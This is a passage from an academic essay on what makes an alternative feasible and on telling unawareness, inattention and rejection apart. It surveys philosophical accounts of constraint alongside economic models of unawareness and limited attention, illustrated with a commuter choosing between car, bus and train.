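The last condition excludes flukes. Someone who hits the bullseye a hundred times in a row while blindfolded has done it, but her decision to do it did not settle whether she would. Southwood therefore denies that an action was feasible just because it happened. A record of behaviour proves that an agent's action was possible, but a single success does not prove that she could have produced it by choosing to.

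Southwood also makes feasibility depend on facts, whereas Hedden makes options depend on the agent's mind. If rescuers have good reason to think that trapped miners are alive, it is rational to work out how to save them. But if the miners are in fact dead, saving them is not a fitting object of deliberation, and so is not feasible.

### Someone who cannot try, and someone who must jump

Southwood's main objection to the 2007 account he co-wrote concerns people who are unable to try. Alarice is a world-class concert pianist with a pathological aversion to the tune *Chopsticks*, which she associates with something terrible in her childhood. She would succeed at once if she tried to play it, so on that account playing it is feasible for her, even though she cannot bring herself to try. Southwood lists Estlund and Lawford-Smith among those who resist the objection. Lawford-Smith leaves an agent's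 own motivation out of the calculation to avoid excusing people who simply won't do what they ought to, though she grants that an extreme phobia can make someone unable to act.

Stemplowska tries to separate the unable from the unwilling by asking about incentives. On her view, an action is feasible if some conceivable incentive would lead the agent to try it and she would then be likely to succeed. A woman who normally can't make herself approach a spider, but would do it for her child's happiness, is normally unwilling rather than unable. A person close to death from exhaustion may be unable to stay awake whatever the reward. Stemplowska makes an exception for conscience, so that if someone would refuse every bribe to commit murder only because she thinks it wrong, murder is still feasible for her. Southwood finds this exception hard to justify, and asks why a person's fears should count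 as limits on what she can do when her moral beliefs do not.

An observer can learn more when someone accepts an incentive than when she refuses it. If Alarice plays *Chopsticks* when someone offers her a million pounds, she was able to try, but refusing the money wouldn't show that she was unable. She might still have accepted something else, and Stemplowska's test includes incentives that nobody could really offer, such as immortality. The observer can't rely on visible effort either. Stemplowska argues that however many sacrifices someone makes while trying, one can still suspect that she didn't really want to succeed. If the signs of a genuine attempt are internal, the person may be deceiving herself.

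Suppose a man is trapped at a third-floor window in a burning building. Nobody can reach him, he will die if he stays, and three in ten people who jump from that height survive. Stemplowska defines an action partly by its result, so giving first aid and saving a life are different actions. By the same reasoning, jumping and surviving the jump are different actions. Jumping is feasible, since he only has to climb over the sill. Surviving the jump is infeasible if the threshold is a 50 per cent chance of success, which seems strange when it is his only hope. Southwood allows the threshold to vary with the stakes, and a three-in-ten chance is surely enough to deliberate about when the alternative is death. A scalar measure avoids the dispute because it gives the probability of success instead of applying a threshold.

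| What makes something feasible | Dancing like a chicken | *Chopsticks*, for Alarice | Surviving the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is likely to do it | No | No | No |
| She would probably succeed if she tried | Yes | Yes | No |
| No hard constraint rules it out | Yes | Yes, if people can always try | Yes |
| Degree: chance of success given trying | High | High | 0.3 |
| Attainable resources allow it (necessary only) | Not ruled out | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
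| Some incentive would make her try, and she would probably succeed | Yes | No | No |
| It is a fitting thing to deliberate about | Yes | No | Yes, if high stakes lower the threshold |

All but one of the accounts agree about the dance, and the exception mistakes what is unlikely for what is infeasible. The accounts disagree about Alarice because they disagree about whether a person's own psychology can make an alternative unavailable to her. For an observer who wants to explain her behaviour, it clearly can. He would misunderstand Alarice if he counted *Chopsticks* among her available alternatives and inferred that she prefers Chopin.

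### Impossible and costly

Some philosophers define feasibility by cost: an outcome is feasible if people can achieve it without undue costs. Southwood objects that being infeasible and being extremely costly seem to be different things. Even a terrible cost is no reason to leave an action out of deliberation if the alternatives are worse. The man at the window may break both legs by jumping, but he should still consider it if staying would be worse. Southwood also reports unpublished work with Matthew Lindauer on how people use the word "feasible". Their subjects were reluctant to apply it to very costly things, but stating the costs openly could remove this reluctance. That suggests people often say "not feasible" to mean "too costly".

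Stemplowska borrows a distinction from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen between how difficult an action is and how costly it is to the person who does it. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult, but not costly to someone who likes the friend. Kissing a frog is easy, but costly to someone who finds it disgusting. Impossibility is the extreme case of difficulty, but no amount of cost makes an action impossible.

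A price that one person could pay may nevertheless make a purchase impossible for another. With £100, the student could have bought the £70 coat by giving up the course, but with £40 and nobody to borrow from, she could not have bought it. Going without a coat is evidence of her preferences only in the first case, and an observer who knows only the price of coats can't tell which case applies. Economists have designed field experiments to test whether a lack of credit is what prevents people from buying something.

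### Fasting, starving and having no acceptable alternative

The economist Amartya Sen makes the same point by comparing someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both may eat equally little and lose the same amount of weight, but the person fasting could eat and chooses not to, while the person starving has no food. Sen concludes that to judge how well someone's life is going, we need to know both what she does and what she was able to do and be, which he calls her *capability*.

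The fasting person's feasible set is {eat, go without} and the starving person's is {go without}. Since both go without, the observer has to look at their circumstances, such as whether they have food in the house, whether they have money and whether the shops are open. Having food in the house does not prove that a person could eat, since they may be too ill to swallow.

Many real cases lie between Sen's two. Suppose a man can eat only if he takes a dangerous job in a mine. Unlike the starving person, he has an alternative to going hungry, but he isn't much like the person who fasts either. In his work on the position of workers under capitalism, Cohen argued that a person is forced to do something when he has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, even if he has an unacceptable one. The miner could refuse the job and starve, so refusal is in his feasible set, but he is still forced to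 take the job.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti also makes acceptable alternatives central, but adds a condition about motive. On her account, a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative. She illustrates this with two cities. Daisy's city is in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave, but she would die in the desert, so she stays. Wendy cannot leave her city because an electric fence surrounds it, but it has everything she could want and she has no wish to go. According to Olsaretti, Wendy stays voluntarily and Daisy does not, even though only Daisy is free to leave.

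Cohen's and Olsaretti's accounts differ about a miner who loves mining. Suppose that his town has no other work, and that he would choose the mine over a safe and well-paid office job. Cohen's formula, taken on its own, implies that he is forced to go down the mine, because he has no acceptable alternative. On Olsaretti's account he goes voluntarily, because the lack of other work isn't his reason for going. In Cohen's defence, the man's contentment doesn't give him any more options, and if he came to hate mining he would have no other job to take. But an explanation of his behaviour that mentioned only the lack of other jobs would be false, which supports Olsaretti's account.

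Both seem right about different questions. Cohen's formula suits a judgement about someone's circumstances, and an observer can apply it by finding out what jobs there are and deciding what counts as acceptable. Olsaretti's suits an explanation of the choice, and to apply it an observer needs evidence about the miner himself, such as whether he stays when an office opens next door. She holds that a standard of acceptability should be objective, based roughly on whether the alternative would leave the person badly off. Otherwise, anyone who disliked ordinary jobs enough could claim to be forced into a glamorous one.

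Beliefs complicate her account, as they complicated the commuter's options. Suppose there is a village with a well an hour's walk from Daisy's city, but Daisy has never heard of it. Then she has an acceptable alternative, but she stays because of what she believes about the desert, and a map might change her mind.

### Before calling a choice constrained

*The Concept of Feasibility* argues that "feasibility" has no single correct meaning, because every claim about what is feasible takes some facts as fixed and lets others vary. It considers a small party that wants participatory democracy. The party should probably take public opinion as given when deciding whether to assemble a parliamentary majority this year, but not when deciding whether to campaign, since a campaign is meant to change public opinion. The claim "She had no choice" is similarly incomplete until the speaker has answered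 four questions.

Whether an alternative is feasible depends on which agent is being considered. A union can pick all the grapes when one worker can't, and two hundred commuters might get the railway to run an earlier train when one couldn't. Lawford-Smith recommends treating other people's motivation as part of an agent's circumstances, but not the agent's own. It would be highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, even though he is unwilling, but his unwillingness severely constrains any other country that would like to take them in.

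Whether an alternative is feasible depends on the period considered. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese today, but she can enrol in a class and speak it later. A constraint on this morning's choice may have been possible to change last year, and an observer assigning blame will want to know whether the agent could have foreseen it.

The observer should say what would have been lost if the agent had taken the alternative, who would have lost it, and what she would have faced otherwise. He should not call the alternative impossible just because the loss would have been large. If he claims that the loss forced her choice, he has to state his standard for an acceptable alternative, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that standard.

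The observer should estimate how likely the agent would be to succeed if she tried, using the methods she knows about, and should say separately whether she was able to try. If people dispute how likely success must be for an alternative to count as feasible, a probability is more useful than a verdict of "feasible" or "infeasible".

On her own and with no way to borrow, the student perhaps could not have afforded both the coat and the course in October. By December, she could almost certainly have afforded both if she had saved £30 by skipping lunches. Anyone who still says she had no choice but to go cold would then have to argue that skipping lunches was not an acceptable alternative.

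## Telling unawareness from inattention and rejection

Suppose the observer has checked the timetable and concluded that the commuter could catch the 7.12. No constraint keeps her off the train, so the reason she drives must lie in what she knows, thinks about or prefers. Besides unawareness, inattention and rejection, the reason could be *uncertainty* or *deliberate neglect*. She is uncertain if she knows that there is a line but not whether a train leaves early enough. She is deliberately neglecting the train if she compared it with the car three years ago, decided against it, and has chosen not to think about it since.

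Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An unaware person can't list all the possibilities, whereas an uncertain person can, even if she has trouble putting probabilities on them.

These five states lead to different behaviour when something about the train changes:

| Her state | Someone mentions the train | The train stops running | The train becomes free |
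|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | She may try it, once she understands what it is | She still drives | She still drives, unless the news reaches her |
| Uncertainty | She still drives, unless she also learns the times | She still drives | She has more reason to look up the times |
| Inattention | She may take it that day and then forget it again | She still drives | She still drives, unless the news reminds her |
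| Deliberate neglect | She still drives | She still drives | She still drives, unless the news makes her compare again |
| Rejection | She still drives | She still drives | She switches if the saving outweighs what she dislikes |

Removing the train is the least useful of these changes, because she drives in every case. It would be informative only if she switched to something else, such as cycling. Under the attention-filter assumption of Masatlioglu and colleagues, that switch would imply that she had been considering the train.

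Mentioning the train separates the cases better, but it ends the unawareness that the observer wants to detect. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. Asking an unaware commuter "Why don't you take the train?" likewise makes him uncertain about the train instead of unaware of it.

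### Why the standard model of knowledge leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of *states*, Ω. Each state is a complete description of how things might be, and an *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which a train runs. When the true state is ω, the agent considers the states in P(ω) possible. She knows an event E if E holds in all of them:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

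Dekel and colleagues illustrate the model with a Sherlock Holmes story. The dog would have barked at a human intruder, and the cat would have howled at a dog. Neither made a sound, so Holmes infers that nobody came. Let *a* be the state with a human intruder, *b* the state with a dog, and *c* the state with no intruder. Watson would recognise *a* from the bark and *b* from the howl, so P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {b}. He doesn't see the significance of silence, so in *c* he rules nothing out and P(c) = {a, b, c}.

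In state *c*, Watson seems unaware that there was a human intruder, because he doesn't know it and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. Suppose we call him unaware of an event when he doesn't know it, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on at every level. Then he is unaware of {a}, the event that there was a human intruder, only in state *c*, so the event "Watson is unaware of {a}" is {c}. He is never unaware of {c}, so the model implies that he is aware of being unaware of a human intruder in particular. This is implausible, because a person who suspects he has overlooked something still can't identify it if he has never thought of it.

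The problem is more general than this example. Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and let ¬ mean "not". Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms:

- *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- *KU introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of E in particular, so KU(E) = ∅.
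- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it, so U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

The standard model adds *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that she always knows whatever is true in every state. Together, these assumptions rule out unawareness altogether:

1. Suppose that the commuter is unaware of E, the event that a train runs. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E), her own unawareness.
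2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, so it is the event Ω. Step 2 therefore implies that she doesn't know Ω.
4. By necessitation, she does know Ω. This is a contradiction, so she can't have been unaware of E.

Weakening necessitation doesn't help much. If we assume only that the agent knows whatever follows from what she knows, then she knows nothing if she is unaware of even one thing. If we assume only that she knows trivial truths about things she is aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains", then she is unaware of everything if she is unaware of one thing.

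Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's use of the same states for both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. Each of the analyst's states specifies whether a train runs. But in the states that an unaware commuter imagines, "a train runs" should be neither true nor false, because those descriptions don't include the proposition.

### Models with several state spaces

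Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoid the contradiction by using several sets of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Schipper illustrates their approach with a firm whose shares are worth $100 each. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower the share value by $20, but has no conception of an innovation that might raise it by $20. The potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit.

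The model needs four spaces. The richest describes both the lawsuit and the innovation, two others describe one each, and the poorest describes neither. Whatever the true state in the richest space, the owner considers possible both states in the space that describes only the lawsuit, so he is uncertain about the lawsuit. The innovation doesn't appear in that space, so he is unaware of it. In each state of the lawsuit space, the states that the buyer considers possible lie in the poorest space, so the owner knows that she hasn't thought of the lawsuit.

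The proof now fails at steps 3 and 4. "She doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state whose vocabulary includes the train, but it isn't true in the poorer spaces, where nobody can express it. An agent whose possibilities lie in a poorer space therefore doesn't know this statement, and her not knowing it no longer contradicts necessitation.

In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) argue that the extra spaces are unnecessary. Dekel and colleagues assume that their axioms hold in every state. But some states only represent what the agent considers possible, and Fritz and Lederman see no reason why the axioms should hold in those. If an agent doesn't know something, the model usually includes a state in which it is false. By steps 1 and 2, an unaware agent doesn't know that she doesn't know of her unawareness, so the model needs a state in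 which she does know of it, and KU introspection fails there. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state standard model in which, at the state of interest, all the axioms hold and the agent is still unaware of something.

Other attempts also stay close to the original model. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) slightly weakens one of the axioms and uses a single space of partial states, while *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) keeps the standard space and changes the definition of knowledge. The theorem of Dekel and colleagues is valid, but their paper's title is too strong, because the theorem excludes only a standard model in which their axioms hold everywhere.

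Fritz and Lederman's distinction between three meanings of "aware" is more useful to an observer. The word can mean attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, or being able to process it. In the Holmes story, Inspector Gregory is unaware that the dog did nothing, but only in the sense that he hasn't attended to it. He understands at once when Holmes points it out.

Plausibility is a poor axiom for attention, because it implies that people are aware of everything they know. In Fritz and Lederman's counterexample, you know there are more than four stars in the universe, but you probably weren't attending to the number of stars until you read this sentence. The forgetful commuter likewise knows that the 7.12 runs, even though she isn't thinking of it when she reaches for her car keys. The axioms suit the commuter who has never heard of the line, but an observer who applied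 them to the forgetful commuter would wrongly conclude that she didn't know about the train.

### A test with two bets

Schipper shows in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* how being unaware of an event can lead to different choices than being certain it won't happen. An observer might still confuse the two, because someone who has never heard of the train and someone who is sure it doesn't run both ignore it when they plan their mornings.

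An event is *null* for an agent if changing what she would receive in that event never affects her choices. Schipper proves that, in his model, an agent is unaware of an event if and only if both the event and its negation are null for her. If she instead believes that the event won't happen, the event is null but its negation isn't.

Suppose three parking permits cost the same and differ only in their small print. Permit A refunds £10 if a train leaves the station before 7.30 tomorrow. Permit B refunds £10 if no train does. The plain permit refunds nothing. If the commuter thinks the probability of such a train is p, and we ignore her attitude to risk, then A's refund is worth 10p to her and B's is worth 10(1 − p). These add up to £10, so anyone who assigns a probability to such a train must value at least one of the refunds.

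| The commuter | Value of A's refund | Value of B's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Is sure that no train runs | £0 | £10 |
| Thinks the chance is even | £5 | £5 |
| Knows that a train runs, but prefers to drive | £10 | £0 |
| Has never conceived of the train | £0 | £0 |

The commuter who prefers to drive still values permit A, because the refund depends on whether the train runs, not on whether she likes taking it. Bets can therefore reveal her beliefs even about an alternative she would never choose.

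In Schipper's example, a buyer chooses between three long contracts to buy a firm that may face a lawsuit. The buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit in the first contract, and the seller bears it in the second. In the third, the seller bears it, but the buyer pays extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts but prefers either to the third, because of the extra payment. A buyer who is unaware that a lawsuit is possible is indifferent between all three.

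The test can separate unawareness from disbelief and from rejection, but in practice it doesn't reliably separate unawareness from inattention. If the commuter doesn't read the small print, her indifference may be due to carelessness, since someone who knows all about the train but skips the clause will also treat the permits as identical. If she does read it, she learns that there might be a train. Schipper concedes that the scope for revealing unawareness is very limited if people become aware of whatever is in the description of an act.

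Schipper also shows that the same choices fit a different model, which combines the states from all the spaces into one large set and assigns probability zero to every state outside the agent's own space. He argues that these zeros can't be her own beliefs, since no one can sensibly claim that she gives an event no chance because she is unaware of it. This seems right, but it is an argument about what she could think, and her choices alone don't show which model is correct.

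### What happens to beliefs when awareness grows

Once the commuter hears of the train, she has to fit it in among the routes she already had in mind. Suppose she thought the quickest way to the nursery tomorrow would be the ring road, with probability 0.6, or the high street, with probability 0.4. She then reads a leaflet about the train and gives it a probability of 0.2 of being quickest. The probabilities for the two roads must now add up to 0.8, but she could divide the 0.8 between them in many ways.

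The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If q is the probability of the new possibility, each old probability p(E) becomes

p′(E) = (1 − q) × p(E)

The probability of the ring road falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and that of the high street to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The ring road is still one and a half times as likely as the high street, as it was before she read the leaflet.

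The rule is called *reverse Bayesianism* because it runs ordinary updating backwards. If she later learned that the train could not be the quickest way, Bayes' rule would remove its 0.2 and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.8, which would bring her back to 0.6 and 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the 0.2, so she has to get it from somewhere else, such as the journey times in the leaflet.

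Keeping the ratios is reasonable if she has learned only that there is another possibility. But suppose the leaflet has a map showing that the railway crosses the high street at a level crossing. She now has a reason to expect delays on the high street, so its probability should fall by more than the ring road's. A defender of the rule can split this into two changes, in which she first adds the train and keeps the ratios, then updates on the news about the crossing. That answer is consistent, but it makes the rule hard to test, because an experimenter would have to measure people's odds on the old possibilities before and after revealing a new one, and make sure that the revelation carried no information about the old ones.

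Karni and Vierø also assume that growing awareness leaves the agent's ranking of lotteries with known odds unchanged. Schipper considers a similar condition and doubts that it holds except in rather special cases. He imagines someone who prefers onions to any other food until she hears that they may cause a fatal disease. Her new awareness changes how she ranks the foods themselves. So if the commuter changes her habits after reading a leaflet, an observer can't assume that her tastes stayed the same and only her list of possibilities grew.

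### Searching for unknown actions

The commuter may not need a leaflet if she suspects that there are other ways to get to work and looks for them. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) models this kind of search. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a standard model of acting over time. In each state, the agent picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. In the paper, the agent knows only some of the available actions but can also choose to *explore*, which may reveal a new one.

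Exploring makes sense only for an agent who realises she may be missing something. That realisation is compatible with KU introspection, because she can know there are actions she hasn't thought of without knowing what they are.

Her prospects depend on D(1, t), the probability that her t-th attempt reveals a new action, given that one remains to be found and all her earlier attempts failed. This probability may rise as she searches, for example, when someone feeling for the power button on a new phone runs out of places to try. It may also fall, such as when a mathematician who has searched for a proof for years begins to doubt that one exists.

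To act *near-optimally*, the agent must be able to get as close as she likes to the best achievable average reward, with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. Halpern and colleagues show that, when the missing actions could improve her reward, this depends on a sum:

- If D(1, t) is always below 1 and D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is finite, no method of learning can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.
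- If the sum is infinite, an algorithm they call URMAX learns to act near-optimally.

Suppose that D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability that t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/2²) × (1 − 1/3²) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

This is about 0.55 after ten attempts and 0.5005 after a thousand. It always stays above one half, so the agent is more likely than not to miss the action however long she searches, even if she knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it would earn her. If instead D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), the probability that t attempts all fail is 1/(t + 1), which is about 0.09 after ten attempts and 0.001 after a thousand.

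An infinite sum doesn't guarantee that she will learn quickly. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, restate the condition for learning in polynomial time, which means that the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem or the required accuracy. The sum of the first T terms must be at least m₁ ln(T) + m₂ for some constants m₁ > 0 and m₂. The sum of 1/(t + 1) grows just fast enough.

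URMAX stops exploring a state for new actions once the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the maximum number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With one state, δ = 0.05 and a constant 10 per cent chance of discovery per attempt, it stops after 44 attempts. The chance of having missed an existing action is then about 1 per cent.

Rong and colleagues apply the model to a humanoid robot that found forward and backward gaits for itself while learning to walk. They use "unaware" loosely, to mean that the robot hasn't identified an action as potentially useful. A designer could describe every sequence of joint movements the robot might make, but nearly all of them would make it fall over.

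An observer with a record of the agent's searches can use the same arithmetic. If discovery is easy and the agent has explored many times, it probably knows about any available action, so not using one begins to look like rejection. If discovery is hard, the observer can infer little from an unused action, even after a long search. An agent that never explores may be satisfied with the actions it knows, or may not suspect that others exist.

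### Unawareness as limited computation

Sometimes a person has all the relevant facts but hasn't put them together. Ben_West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes modelling unawareness this way. He gives the example of someone who knows that people who give up beef eat more small animals, and that small animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie. She may still not have noticed that a campaign against beef could increase the total days animals spend on factory farms. Hearing the argument gives her the result of a calculation she hadn't done.

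The proposal replies to DiGiovanni, who argues that when past discoveries have repeatedly reversed our judgement of which action is better, we should expect more reversals and suspend judgement. Ben_West tries to put a limit on the risk. Let v be the agent's current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the expected square of the total change in that estimate if she went on thinking for ever. Assume that she can't predict the direction in which further thought will move her estimate, since otherwise she should already have moved it. R is then the variance of her final estimate around v, and a standard inequality gives

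P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + (|v| / √R)²)

If the commuter scores the train 10 points above the car and √R is 5, the chance that more thought would reverse her ranking is at most 1/(1 + 2²), or 20 per cent. If √R is 10, the limit rises to 50 per cent.

She has to estimate R from how much her mind has changed so far. Ben_West expects this to work because people tend to think first of the considerations that matter most to them, so later ones usually change their minds less. He compares the method to the chess program Stockfish, which searches longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that chess engines rely on heuristics trained on many games, whereas the future may not resemble anything we have experienced. Ben_West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but agreed that some scepticism about the estimate of R is warranted.

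That concession matters because unawareness is likely to distort R. A commuter who has thought only about roads for ten years may have a very stable estimate of the best route and a very small R, and the formula will imply that more thought is unlikely to change her mind. That may even be true, because thinking more about roads won't make her aware of a railway. Ben_West restricts his claim to choosing well with the information one has, and treats missing facts as a separate problem. The chess comparison has the same limit, because the rules of chess define every legal move and a player only has to work out the consequences.

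The proposal therefore covers what Fritz and Lederman call the ability to process and leaves out the inability to conceive. It also differs less from models with several state spaces than Ben_West suggests when he denies that unawareness is a defect of the state space. *Unawareness of Theorems* uses several state spaces to study otherwise rational people who make mistakes because they are unaware of a theorem.

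An observer can try to tell inattention from unawareness by giving the commuter time to think but no new facts. If the train times and the nursery's closing time are pinned to her fridge but she has never compared them, half an hour to do so may be enough for her to take the train. If she has never heard of the line, she will spend the half hour comparing roads.

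## Comparing choices from different menus

An observer who would rather not question the commuter can wait for her menu to change. Suppose the town also has a bus, and over a year he records what she does on four kinds of morning:

| Morning | Menu | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | car, bus, train | car |
| Railway closed for repairs | car, bus | car |
| Car at the garage | bus, train | bus |
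| Bus drivers on strike | car, train | train |

Let x be the car, y the bus and z the train, and let c(xyz) be an agent's choice from the menu {x, y, z}. Suppose c(xyz) = x, c(xy) = x, c(yz) = y and c(xz) = z. If the agent considers everything on every menu, the agent prefers the car to the bus, the bus to the train and the train to the car, which no preference ordering allows.

When a strike removes the bus, she switches from the car to the train, even though she wasn't taking the bus. This is a *choice reversal*, in which removing an option the agent did not choose changes what she chooses. Masatlioglu and colleagues use reversals to infer both what an agent prefers and what she considered.

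### What a reversal reveals

Their method assumes that Γ is an attention filter, so losing an item that the agent overlooks doesn't change what she considers. With S \ x standing for the menu S without x, the condition is:

If x ∉ Γ(S), then Γ(S \ x) = Γ(S).

A person who reads only the first page of search results meets this condition, because deleting a result from the second page doesn't change what she sees. So does someone who doesn't realise she is overlooking anything, because she won't notice when an overlooked item disappears. Masatlioglu and colleagues argue that the condition also holds for a person who decides sensibly what is worth inspecting. If she inspects only a and b when c and d are also available, losing d gives her no reason to inspect c, which she could have inspected before. They make an exception for cases where the menu itself carries information, such as when a missing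 product makes her suspicious of the shop.

Now suppose that the agent takes x from a menu T, but takes something else once y has gone.

1. If she had not considered y in T, her consideration set would be the same with and without it.
2. She would then have taken x both times, because she takes the best item she considers.
3. She did not, so she considered y in T.
4. She took x while considering y, so x ≻ y.

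The commuter therefore considers the bus on ordinary mornings and prefers the car to it. This inference is about the car and the bus, even though the strike made her switch from the car to the train.

The observer can chain such inferences. If one reversal reveals that x ≻ y and another that y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that nothing else follows about her preferences. Any ordering that agrees with the revealed preferences can produce the observed choices if, on every menu, she overlooks exactly the items she likes better than the one she takes. The items she notices then form an attention filter, because removing an overlooked item never changes her choice. If it did, the reversal would have revealed that she preferred the chosen item to the overlooked one, which contradicts the ordering.

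For the commuter, this recipe gives a different set of consideration sets for each ordering:

| Menu | She takes | She considers, if train ≻ car ≻ bus | She considers, if car ≻ bus ≻ train |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, bus, train | car | car, bus | car, bus, train |
| car, bus | car | car, bus | car, bus |
| bus, train | bus | bus | bus, train |
| car, train | train | car, train | train |

If she likes the train best, she overlooks it whenever there is a bus, perhaps because her travel app lists trains only when no bus is running. If she likes the train least, she fails to think of the car during a strike, perhaps because local radio presenters keep telling everyone to go to the station. The train could also rank between the other two. The observer can infer only that she prefers the car to the bus, because every ordering that fits her choices ranks them that way, so the council still can't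 tell whether to send her a leaflet about the train.

### Revealed inattention and a weaker axiom

Revealed preferences also show which items an agent overlooked. If her choices reveal that she prefers x to the item she took from a menu S containing x, she can't have considered x when choosing from S.

It is harder to show that she considered an item x that she did not choose from a menu S. If removing x from S changes her choice, she must have considered it. A change in her choice from another menu T sometimes shows this too. Suppose that removing x from T changes her choice, so she considers x in T. Suppose also that her choices reveal that she prefers every item found only in S to her choice from S, and every item found only in T to her choice from T. She must have overlooked all of these items, and removing overlooked items does not change which items she considers. She therefore considers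 the same items in S as in T, including x.

Masatlioglu and colleagues show how much this can matter using the example of a customer who visits only the front aisle of a two-aisle supermarket. That aisle has room for two products. It always includes y and z when they are in stock, and x comes in a box too big to share an aisle with y.

- With x, y, z and t all in stock, the front aisle holds y and z, and she takes z.
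- When y sells out, x moves to the front aisle, and she takes x.
- When z sells out as well, t joins x, and she takes t.

When y went out of stock, her choice changed from z to x, so z ≻ y. When z then went out of stock, her choice changed from x to t, so x ≻ z. She therefore prefers x to y, although she never takes x when y is in stock. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had proposed that y is better for a person than x if she sometimes takes y when x is available and never takes x when y is available. By that rule, this customer is better off with y, although she prefers x. Bernheim and Rangel wanted a rule that did not depend on any theory of how people choose, but theirs gives the right answer only if the customer considers what is in stock.

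The method can also fail a test. One way to put the weak axiom is that every set S has a best member, m, which the agent takes from any menu T that contains it, as long as her choice from T lies in S. Under limited attention, m might be on the menu without her considering it. The weakened axiom therefore applies only when removing m changes her choice:

Every nonempty set S of alternatives contains an m such that, for every menu T containing m, if the agent's choice c(T) is in S and removing m from T changes the choice, then c(T) = m.

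An agent's choices satisfy this axiom if and only if some preference ordering and some attention filter can together produce them. Equivalently, the revealed preferences contain no cycles.

Suppose the commuter also owns a bicycle. When the railway is closed, she takes the bus from {car, bus, bicycle}, but she cycles if the car is at the garage. This change reveals that she prefers the bus to the car, but the strike revealed the opposite. No attention filter can produce both results, so the observer would have to give up the assumption that she has an attention filter or that her preferences are stable.

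### A rival assumption about attention

Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2017), in *When more is less*, study people who may be worse off with more options because they consider only some of them. Their assumption is that anything a shopper notices on a crowded shelf, she will also notice on an emptier one. In symbols:

If x ∈ Γ(T), then x ∈ Γ(S) for every smaller menu S that contains x.

This changes what we can infer from a reversal. Suppose an agent takes x from a large menu and y from a smaller one that still contains x. She must have considered x in the large menu, because she took it, so she also considered it in the smaller one. She took y there instead, so she prefers y to x (y ≻ x).

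The commuter drives on ordinary mornings, so she must also consider the car during a strike. She takes the train then, so she prefers the train to the car. The explanation in which she likes the train least now fails, because it requires her to stop noticing the car when the bus disappears. She must also overlook the train on ordinary mornings, so a leaflet might help. But the observer can no longer say that she prefers the car to the bus, because she may like the bus best and notice it only when the car is at the garage.

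The same four choices therefore yield car ≻ bus under one assumption and train ≻ car under the other. If both assumptions hold, the choices give the complete ordering train ≻ car ≻ bus. *Path-Independent Consideration* (Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2021) examines agents who satisfy both assumptions and shows that nobody can manipulate such an agent's choice by changing how the options are presented.

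The two assumptions can imply opposite preferences. Suppose another commuter takes the train when the car, bus and train are all available, but drives when either the bus or the train is missing, and takes the bus when there is no car. Removing either the car or the bus makes him abandon the train, so if he has an attention filter, the train is his favourite. Under the rival assumption, he notices the train whenever it runs. He rejects it when the only alternative is the car or the bus, so it is his least favourite. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest one explanation for choices like his. He finds it hard to decide between the car and the bus, so when both are available he searches harder and discovers the train.

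The observer has to choose between the assumptions based on how the agent comes to notice things. The rival assumption seems reasonable for a shopper with five minutes to look over a long shelf. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) cites eye-tracking research by Thomas, Molter and Krajbich, who found that people inspect more items in total as a menu grows, but are less likely to inspect any particular one. For example, if people look at 4 items on a menu of 8 and 6 on a menu of 24, the average item's chance of being seen falls from a half to a quarter.

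The rival assumption fails for someone who shops for a bicycle at whichever store has the widest range. If that store sells out of a few models, she may go to a different one and no longer notice a bicycle that the first store still stocks. The attention filter fails when taking an ignored product off the shelf makes the one behind it easier to see.

### When the recorded menu is wrong

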